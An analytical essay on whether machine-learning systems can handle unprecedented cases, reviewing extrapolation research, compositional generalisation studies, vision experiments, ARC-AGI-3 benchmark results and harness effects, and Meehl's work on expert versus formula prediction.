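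Simulation can show how the car responds to an event, but not how often the event occurs. Suppose the car crashes in 2% of simulated runs in which a lorry loses its load. If lorries lose their loads in front of the car once every 50 million miles, that adds one crash per 2.5 billion miles. The 50 million figure has to come from real driving, and an error in it makes the 2.5 billion figure wrong by the same proportion, even if the simulator is perfect.

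Simulation also requires somebody to think of the event or write a program that generates it, so it helps most with rare events that people can imagine. A simulation of one car at one dark traffic light would probably have gone well in 2025, because the real cars crossed thousands of such lights. The engineers would have had to simulate the fleet, the call centre and the mobile network together to find the problem in advance.

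### How office work differs from driving

When a driverless car meets a case it doesn't understand, its default is to stop and ask for help. This usually works, but it failed in San Francisco because the stopped car was an obstacle. A claims system has a much safer default, since it can set the aquarium claim aside until Thursday without blocking anything. It could therefore refer far more cases to people than a car can, and those cases could wait if a storm brought too many at once.

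A Waymo car's mistakes are easier to see than a claims system's. A collision sets off sensors, and the law requires Waymo to report it. If a claims system wrongly refuses a policyholder, he may give up, and the file will look like a correct refusal. The insurer would then train the next version on that mistake. The system's error rate could look as good as Waymo's crash rate even though nobody knew the true rate.

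Some office cases also change in response to the system that handles them. A fraudster who learns which stories an insurer's system accepts will tell more of them. Other road users adapt to driverless cars too, but most of them have no reason to want a crash, whereas in fraud and litigation somebody may be working full-time to produce a case the system has not seen.

Simulation is harder to use for office work. A driving simulator can work out whether two cars collide, because the physics is well known. An insurer could invent a thousand variations on the plumbed-in aquarium, with different tanks, tenants and pipes, but no simulator can calculate whether each tank is a "fixed domestic installation". Even if a court decided one of these cases, or the insurer adopted a rule, someone would still have to judge how far that decision applied to the other 999.

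## What do neural networks do outside the range of their training?

The argument's third premise is that a system trained on examples extrapolates unreliably to cases unlike them. Researchers have tested this for decades, and they disagree partly because they define "extrapolate" differently. Under one definition, a good image classifier extrapolates on almost every picture it classifies correctly.

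### Inside and outside the data

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) is the source of that definition. Suppose an insurer plots its old claims by house age and claim size. A rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose their *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. A new claim inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside it as extrapolation.

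With two features, most new claims fall inside the hull, but with 100 features almost none do. To see why, suppose the features are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical new claim is then about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units from the centre. The direction of the line from the centre to the new claim doesn't depend on the old claims, so their positions along it follow the same bell curve as any single feature. Each old claim therefore has about one chance in $10^{23}$ of reaching 10, and unless one does, the new claim is outside the hull.

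Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) prove in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* that, for data like these, the number of examples needed to enclose most new cases grows roughly as $e^{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of features. For 100 features, that is on the order of $10^{21}$ or more. Balestriero and colleagues give a smaller formula, $2^{d/2}/d$, for points spread evenly through a ball, which yields about $10^{13}$. However, the theorem they cite gives the number of points needed before any of them lies inside the hull of the rest. By Bonnet and colleagues' result, enclosing most new points in the ball would take about $10^{101}$, so the error makes Balestriero and colleagues' case look weaker than it is.

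They also tested photographs, using a network already trained to classify pictures. The network represents each picture internally with 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will fail. The loan files with 20 yes/no features are an example. Each possible file is a corner of a 20-dimensional cube, and no corner lies inside the hull of the others. A program that learned the right rule from 2,500 files would therefore be extrapolating on every new file that did not duplicate one of those, yet it would get almost all of them right.

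Marcus used a different definition of extrapolation when he said that networks do it badly. He trained networks to copy even numbers, and they succeeded on new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Under the hull definition, the new even numbers and the odd numbers are all outside the training data, because each number is a separate corner of a cube. Marcus counts only the odd numbers as outside, because the last digit never varied in training. Only his definition separates the numbers the networks could copy from those they couldn't.

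Distance from the training data may be a more useful measure than whether a case falls inside the hull. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found that most test cases were inside the hull in the last internal layer of several typical networks, contrary to what Balestriero and his co-authors had found in their network. He also found that measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than being inside or outside the hull did. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) adds that ordinary test photographs lie outside the hull but much nearer to it than random data would, so a network's typical success is on a case slightly outside its training data.

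### Three ways for a case to be new

An insurance claim can be new because one of its values is unusual, such as a £40 million storm claim when the largest in the files is £2 million. It can also be new because it combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way. Aquariums, tenants, kitchen pipes and the law on fixtures all appear in a language model's pretraining text, but perhaps never together.

The rules may also have changed since training. Suppose a court decides that anything connected to the mains counts as a fixed installation. The right decision on an ordinary claim for a leaking dishwasher would then change. Better generalisation cannot help, because nothing in the claim shows that the rules have changed. A human handler who had not heard about the ruling would get it wrong too. Someone has to tell the handler, or put the ruling in the model's prompt.

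Unusual values and new combinations are harder to handle, because the system may generalize incorrectly from its examples even when they contain the information it needs.

### Why some networks continue in a straight line

Researchers can explain fairly completely what one common type of network does with unusual values. This type is built from simple units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A graph of one unit's output is flat, then bends and rises in a straight line. Combining many units produces a graph of straight pieces joined at bends, and training adjusts the pieces until they follow the data.

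The predictions of any such network must eventually follow a straight line, because the network has a limited number of bends. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. They trained networks on several curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond that range, along directions leading out from the origin. Each line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions ($R^2$ > 0.99). They also proved that the predictions become linear for very wide two-layer networks under idealised training.

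Suppose a network learns $y = x^2$ from examples between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$ the curve has a slope of 2, so a network that continued along the tangent would predict $2x - 1$ from there on.

| $x$ | True value, $x^2$ | Tangent, $2x-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

A real network may not follow the tangent exactly, because its slope depends on the data and the training. But no straight line can follow the curve for long. A line from the same point with a slope of 4 would be right at $x = 3$ but would predict 37 at $x = 10$. If flood damage rose with the square of the water's depth, and the files covered floods of up to a metre, a system that continued along the tangent would estimate the damage from a three-metre flood at little more than half the true amount, however accurate it had been on shallower floods.

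Extending a straight line beyond the training data is an advantage when the true relationship is also a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that a network of this type can then be right at any distance from its data, provided the examples cover every direction. In the idealised case, it needs only two well-chosen examples per feature, so 200 examples would be enough for 100 features. It can fail if one feature never varies in training, as happened with the last digit in Marcus's experiment. Xu and colleagues give the example of a picture collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so the background never varies among the camel pictures.

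Networks with other types of unit extrapolate differently. In the same experiments, a two-layer network whose units squared their inputs extrapolated $x^2$ well, but a four-layer version did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. How a network behaves outside its training range therefore depends on the assumptions built into its design.

### Building in the right structure

Since design matters so much, an engineer who knows something about the task can choose one that extrapolates correctly. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with the problem of finding the shortest route through a network of roads. A standard method works outward from the depot, updating the distance to each junction $u$ by the rule

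$$d_k(u) = \min_v \big[\, d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u) \,\big]$$

Here $d_k(u)$ is the length of the shortest route to $u$ that uses at most $k$ roads, and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road from junction $v$ to $u$. If one neighbouring junction is 3 miles from the depot and 4 from $u$, and another is 2 miles from the depot and 6 from $u$, the answer is 7 miles, the smaller of 3 + 4 and 2 + 6.

A *graph neural network* calculates a value for each junction from the values of its neighbours. If its designers make it take the minimum, the learned part only has to add two numbers. Addition is a straight-line function, so the network is still right when the roads are 300 and 400 miles long. In the more common design, the network adds up the results from all the neighbours, so the learned part has to approximate the minimum, which is not a straight-line function. The design with the built-in minimum did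 far better outside the training range, while the two designs differed much less inside it.

The network still needed varied examples. Errors rose when all the training maps had very few roads or very many. In another test, networks had to find the largest number of roads meeting at any junction. They did worse when every junction on a training map had the same number of roads.

Engineers can also put the structure into the data. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity, and the networks did badly with masses and distances outside the training range. Performance improved when the researchers gave the networks a term from Newton's law, already calculated for each pair of objects, so the networks only had to add the terms up. This works because Newton had already found the law, but there is no such formula for deciding whether a large aquarium is part of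 a kitchen.

Pretraining may supply some of what an engineer cannot. Xu and colleagues suggest that broad training can give cases with similar meanings similar descriptions, so that a model represents an unfamiliar case much like familiar ones. For example, a language model might represent the aquarium claim as a question about fixtures, which it has read about many times. Their proofs do not cover language models, which differ in design from both kinds of network they studied.

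### A limit on the error for new cases

Learning theory offers a more general guarantee that does not depend on the type of network. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved it in work that *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) counts among the cornerstones of the subject. For a learned rule $h$, it can take the form

$$e_{\text{new}}(h) \le e_{\text{old}}(h) + D + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the rule's error rate on old cases. $D$ measures how much the new cases differ from the old. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of rules the system could have learned, between how often the two rules disagree on old cases and how often they disagree on new ones. $\lambda$ is the lowest total any one of those rules can reach when its error rates on old and new cases are added together.

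To prove this, let $h^*$ be the best single rule for both old and new cases. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a new case, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $D$ higher on new cases than on old ones. On old cases they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $e_{\text{old}}(h) + e_{\text{old}}(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

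Suppose an English insurer starts selling policies in Ireland. Its system has a 2% error rate on English claims, $D$ is 5%, and some rule has a combined error of 1% on English and Irish claims. The insurer then knows, before the system decides any Irish claims, that it will be wrong on at most 8% of them.

The bound is often useless for the cases in the argument about jobs. In Marcus's experiment, "copy the number" and "copy the number, but end with 0" agree on every even number and disagree on every odd one. $D$ is 100%, so the bound does not rule out the network being wrong every time, as it was. The bound is also useless when the rules change. If a court ruling reverses the right answer for a whole class of claims, any rule that was right before is wrong afterwards, so $\lambda$ is large. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that a classifier trained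 on the old cases can then never be approximately correct on the new ones.

Even when $\lambda$ is small, nobody can calculate it without the right answers for the new cases, and those answers are missing when the cases are unprecedented. Like the bounds for the loan files, this bound is an average, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single unusual claim.

The system may still succeed, because the bound is only an upper limit on its error. A network that happened to learn "copy the number" would get every odd number right, even with the same $D$ of 100%. Theory allows both success and failure, so researchers have to run experiments.

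### New combinations of familiar words

Once people know what "skip" means, they understand "skip backwards" without further examples. In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks can do this, using a small made-up language of commands called SCAN. The network had to turn a command such as "walk twice" into the actions WALK WALK.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that the networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample of the whole set. They did very badly when the test required longer sequences of actions than those in training, or when they had to use a word in combinations after seeing it only on its own. Lake and Baroni suggested that this weakness is probably one reason networks need very large training sets. A learner that can't combine what it knows needs separate examples of each combination,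 and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

Six years later they largely fixed the failure with single words. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used an ordinary transformer and changed only how they trained it. Instead of learning one language, the network practised on a long series of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings. It could not memorise what "jump" meant, so it had to work out the meaning from a few examples supplied with each task and then use the word in new combinations. These are the error rates on three SCAN tests:

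| Test | Standard training | Training for composition |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" in combinations, after one example of it alone | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| New uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| New uses of "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |

The researchers also compared the method with 25 people, who learned an invented language in which, for instance, "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three. After 14 examples, the participants got 80.7% of new instructions exactly right. A network with only 1.4 million parameters scored 82.4%, and it made some of the same kinds of mistake because its training had included typical human errors. When the researchers took the network's best answer to each question instead of sampling its answers, the network from the most successful training run got everything right.

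This is strong evidence that neural networks can combine familiar parts in new ways, although the network had practised on 100,000 small tasks of the same general form. When Lake and Baroni gave their SCAN network commands that required longer outputs than any in its training, it failed every time. In a second test, it also failed on every sentence with a new and more complex structure. But the network for the invented language got 77.8% of longer answers right, compared with 72.5% for people, so a different kind of practice may help with length too.

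Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when the new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the words and combinations are new. For an insurer, practice on interpreting unfamiliar policy terms could therefore prepare a system for terms it has never seen. But someone would have to choose the right kind of practice before the unusual claims arrived.

### Reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles

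Current language models often write out their intermediate steps before answering, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. This might help with new cases, since each step can be familiar even if the whole problem is not. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* The researchers trained models from scratch on letter puzzles so that they would know exactly what the training data contained.

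The puzzles used two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote down the intermediate result before the answer.

On combinations from its training, the model reproduced the whole chain exactly every time. Zhao and colleagues then trained it on three of the four combinations and tested it on the fourth, moving letters twice. The model had seen this operation many times, but never twice in a row. Exact matches fell to 0.01% because the final answers were almost always wrong, although the intermediate steps were right every time.

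A different test produced the opposite pattern. A model that had learned to replace the letters of a word and then move them got every answer right when the order was reversed, but wrote the wrong intermediate steps. The order doesn't affect the result, so both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN. Together, the tests suggest that correct-looking reasoning is weak evidence of a correct answer on an unfamiliar case. An insurer that checked only the reasoning in the letters a model writes could miss a wrong decision.

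The paper also reports scores of 0% when a puzzle used an operation missing from the training data. These scores are less informative than they look, because the model was trained only on the puzzles and had no way to learn what the new operation did. A person with the same information would also have failed.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. But further training with about 0.015% of the missing kind of puzzle quickly fixed the failure on new combinations. So premise 1 can be true in that the model needs examples of the new kind, even though it needs only a small number.

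Model size alone doesn't explain the failures, at least up to 14 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues' smallest model had only 62,000 parameters, but they saw similar behaviour in models they trained with up to 3 billion. They also found the same trends when they took two existing language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and trained them further on the puzzles. Even these are small next to the leading models of 2026.

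The narrowness of the training is a more serious problem. Training on three combinations of two operations gives a model little evidence that operations combine freely. Lake and Baroni's network learned this from varied practice, and a large language model sees many kinds of combination in pretraining. The two existing language models had that background, but they gave random answers to the puzzles until the researchers trained them on a narrow set, which may have taught them the same narrow habits. In the potion and grid-game experiments and in Learn2Play Bench, models applied their general knowledge to new rules without any such training, and the strongest did about as well as typical students. The letter puzzles are therefore better evidence of the effects of narrow training than of the limits of broad training.

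### Cats filled with crosses

Vision offers some of the clearest comparisons between networks and people, because researchers can show both the same altered picture. A study by Mugihiko Kato and colleagues, published in *iScience* in September 2026, compared people with more than 200 vision networks. According to a German-language agency report on the Swiss news site cash.ch, the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became plain black silhouettes. Others kept only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but not the overall outline.

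None of the networks matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions. When the silhouette was the only clue, people did consistently better than the networks. In a further experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail.

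These pictures are new combinations, since the networks had learned from plenty of cats and plenty of grids. The labels had some basis, because a shape full of crosses looks a little like a crossword. They show whether the network gives more weight to outline or texture when the two suggest different answers. In ordinary photographs the two nearly always agree, so a network can do well by relying on either. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) explains that networks often use an easy clue when several would work.

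Other studies support this. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, had already found that networks were less sensitive than people to how the parts of an animal's silhouette fit together. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), which used 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures, also describes people as relying heavily on shape and networks as leaning toward texture.

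More varied training helps in some cases but not others. In Kato's study, networks trained on pictures with written descriptions came much closer to human accuracy overall than ordinary image networks did. They lost that advantage when an object's outline was broken up or was the only thing left. This matters for driverless cars, which may detect little more than an outline in fog or at dusk.

Training on images from several viewpoints may help more. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) evaluated networks trained on sequences of such images, along with information about how the camera had moved. They were the first networks to match human accuracy in the paper's experiments on three-dimensional shape, probably because texture alone does not reveal how an object will look from the other side, so the training rewards learning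 its shape. However, the test was different from Kato's, and a network that passes it might still mistake a cat filled with crosses for a crossword.

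## How well do the strongest current systems solve problems designed to be new?

The letter puzzles and altered pictures mostly tested small or specialised networks. The strongest systems are trained on so much text that researchers have to invent problems to be sure the systems haven't seen them before.

The best-known tests built from problems designed to be new are the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, instead of by how skilled it already is. A program that has played ten million games of chess may beat every person alive, but someone who plays decently after twenty games has learned far more from each game.

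Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and recounts their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help, and the rules use only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

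Two people tried the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20%. Language models also did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. When ARC Prize published the results of its 2025 contest, the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

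### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click cells. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which shape to control or how to win.

In the game ls20, the player moves through a maze towards a door. The player has to match the target's colour, shape and rotation and reach it before running out of energy (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*). *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes how an early version of the game introduced these rules gradually. On level 1, the player has to find an object that changes the shape of a key, use it until the key fits the door, and then walk to the door. Level 2 adds items that refill the player's energy. On level 3 the key's colour matters too,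 and by level 8 the player can see only part of the maze.

A person can finish the first level in about 10 moves. Someone pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning it, and random play almost never works on later levels.

The score depends on how many moves the player uses. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the AI takes $a$, its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

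An AI that takes 20 moves where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The score doesn't depend on how much the AI thinks between moves, so it measures how much experience of the game the AI needs, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not solve all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two finished every level. The human baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished a level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but ARC Prize's choice of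 baseline makes it plausible that the average is far below 100%.

### From half a percent to 99.9%

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 hidden. It tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden ones, called the semi-private set. These are the best scores at each date, with GPT-5.6 Sol added for comparison:

| Model | When (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
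| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model keeps between moves. The standard harness lets the model keep notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves, and it summarises a long session instead of cutting off the beginning.

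The low scores in the spring came partly from poor reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff examined 160 replays with the help of AI tools and checked the findings by hand. Both models identified what their moves did but explained it with the wrong rule. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for Breakout, an arcade game where a ball knocks out bricks. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept acting on a version of that theory and never recovered.

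Poor memory also lowered the scores. OpenAI found that the harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once a session grew beyond 175,000 characters, the model also lost its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long sessions raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the harness had an even larger effect on Astra's score. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored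 62.7%.

ARC Prize at first defended testing every model without provider-specific settings but now publishes scores both with and without them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter probably gives the fairer comparison with people, who can also remember their recent thinking. It does not tell the model the rules of any game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some outside researchers nevertheless attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize's description of the adapter gives little support to that explanation for ARC-AGI-3, because the adapter's main features are forms of memory.

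Better memory can't explain all of Astra's success either. Sol had very similar memory features when it scored 38.3% on the public games, which ARC Prize designed to be easier than the hidden ones.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it could finish the games. At least in these games, the best AI systems no longer need more examples than people to learn something new. The comparison counts only moves made during the game, so it leaves out what Astra learned in training and what people learned before the test.

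Astra's best run was expensive, costing $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished, although many of their attempts failed.

### How much help comes from people

Other results since September show how much a weaker system can gain from human design. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes an entry in ARC Prize's competition, which gives each program nine hours on a single graphics processor and no internet access. The system uses a small, openly available Qwen model and scored 16.53 on the hidden games. The winner of the competition's first milestone had scored 1.21.

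Much of the improvement appears to come from software that Banwait wrote to describe the screen for the model. The software lists the objects, works out which areas connect, and suggests what each object might do and how to check this quickly. Its factual descriptions stayed accurate on 23 games that Banwait had not used while building it, but its guesses about what objects were for were right only 6% to 50% of the time.

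Banwait concludes that models fail because they can't see the games properly, not because they can't plan. When he gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 as a long list of numbers, it used 200 to 300 moves without finishing. When he gave it a picture of the same level, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. He ran this test only once, and ARC Prize has evidence against his conclusion. In a variant of one game, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. The model still received the screen in the usual format, so the format did not prevent it from playing well.

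That harness didn't help in a different game, where Opus 4.6 scored 0% both with and without it. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, and found that these harnesses worked extremely well on some of the others and not at all on the rest. Similarly, if an insurer's staff wrote detailed instructions for handling unusual water claims, those instructions might not help an AI handle an unusual theft claim.

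Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, studied what instructions add when the model already has the relevant information. He compared a general agent with one whose working methods he had designed for ARC-AGI-3, and the specialised agent did better, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its extra instructions covered things like how to organise notes and when to restart a level, and included no game rules or solutions. Moving the restart decisions to a small script recovered 34% to 60% of the difference.

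He also gave agents seven practice mazes before a harder one. GPT-5.5 did worse after the practice than without it. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with practice at one reasoning setting, but the effects were smaller and mixed at a higher setting. Extra examples can therefore hurt performance if the model learns the wrong thing from them or uses them badly.

### New problems or familiar practice?

Astra's score of 99.9% could mean either that it handles novelty well or that it had practised on so many similar games that the hidden ones were no longer very new.

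ARC Prize believes something like the second happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it presented the grids as numbers without saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers, so its training data must have included ARC-AGI material.

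The test puzzles were private, so a model that knew the colour code still wouldn't know the answers. But a company could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. If they covered the possible rules densely enough, a private puzzle would usually be close to one the model had practised. ARC Prize thinks this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it.

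ARC Prize gave the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different mechanics from the public ones. Its designers also compared games in pairs, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. A score on the public games is weak evidence that a system can solve new problems, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with a self-reported 100% on the public games.

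A company could still train a model on thousands of invented games with the same kind of screen and controls. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't inspect everything that went into Astra's training.

In early 2026, models that could already solve many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored below 1% on the games, so skill with one format did not carry over well to the next, although the harness made the drop look worse. However, Astra also did better than the average student in Learn2Play Bench, whose text games look nothing like coloured grids, and practice on ARC-style games alone is unlikely to explain that result. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. But the game is a sequel, so the training data may include a great deal about how the original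 works.

To separate the two explanations more clearly, a company could train two copies of a model that differed only in whether they practised on ARC-like games, then test both on the hidden set. If the copy with practice scored 99% and the other scored 95%, most of the ability would be general. If the other scored 20%, most of it would depend on the practice. Only the companies can run this test at full scale. Outsiders could instead design games with a new kind of screen, new controls and new types of goal, and test models before anyone had time to train on them. If models did much worse on these games than on the earlier ones, but people didn't, that would suggest the earlier games had become familiar to the models.

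AI could still automate a lot of work if the second explanation is right. An insurer wouldn't care whether a claims system had learned its skill by practising on similar tasks, as Lake and Baroni's network did. ARC Prize argued in the spring of 2026 that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly. Games show when a level is complete, but there is no such check for the aquarium claim.

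ARC Prize itself does not consider Astra's score proof of artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result, none of which is true of the plumbed-in aquarium.

### Problems nobody has solved

An AI system cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem in mathematics, because no answer is known. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's games with the standard harness, so a model that does well on very hard problems can still do poorly on simple unfamiliar ones, at least when the harness limits its memory.

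A single success doesn't show how often the model fails, so researchers need a list of problems chosen in advance. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems, and Astra solved two of them (about 3%) in a run with a fixed budget. Mathematicians had not solved these problems either, so the low score doesn't show that the model falls short of people. The two solutions show that it sometimes goes beyond what anyone has written down.

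Mathematics also has an advantage over most office work because other people or a computer can check a finished proof. Research with no such check has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected the agents' papers. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that a system can carry out all the technical steps of a new project and still not produce something that an expert in the subject would accept.

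Another proposal is to train a model only on text written before some discovery and then test whether it can make that discovery. For example, researchers could ask a model trained only on text written through 1911 to find a better theory of gravity. If it came up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, it could not have copied the answer.

The test would need careful preparation because modern text could slip in through a new introduction to an old book or a scan that a library had misdated. The researchers could also give away part of the answer by asking how gravity might bend space, which is much of the idea that Einstein had to find. A fair prompt would include only what a physicist of the time knew, such as the small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

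If the model succeeded, that would be strong evidence that a learned system can go well beyond its examples. Failure would be harder to interpret. The model would probably be weaker than today's leading models, which use trillions of tokens, because far less text than that survives from before 1911. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity, but most of them could have done a job that required judgement.

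## Do human experts judge unprecedented cases better?

The argument about jobs assumes that human experts do better than machines in unprecedented cases. Its best-known example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who was otherwise one of the sharpest critics of expert judgement.

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Suppose it gives a 90% chance based on his age, job and personality. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's data may contain none, so the formula doesn't account for them. The observer may never have seen an injured man skip a film either, but she can predict that he will stay home from what she knows about broken legs and plaster casts.

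Unlike the formula, she noticed the leg and understood what it meant. The training text of a current language model also covers plaster casts, so the model would probably make the same correction if someone told it about the leg. The example now mainly shows that a system needs access to the relevant facts.

### Seeing too many exceptions

Meehl doubted that experts could tell which cases were real exceptions to a formula. In 1989, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed the evidence in *Science* and concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula do so too often, and that their overrides are wrong more often than right.

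In an invented example, a formula makes 1,000 yes/no predictions and gets 800 right. Ten of its mistakes are broken legs, and an expert corrects all ten. She also overrides the formula in 90 other cases that look unusual to her. The formula was right in 72 of those, so she gets only 18 right. Her overrides gain 10 correct predictions in the first group and lose 54 in the second, which lowers the total from 800 to 756. With two possible answers, overriding helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks.

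A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in which experts and a fixed procedure, such as a formula, predicted the same outcomes in medicine, psychology and related fields. The procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The procedures kept their advantage over more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview data.

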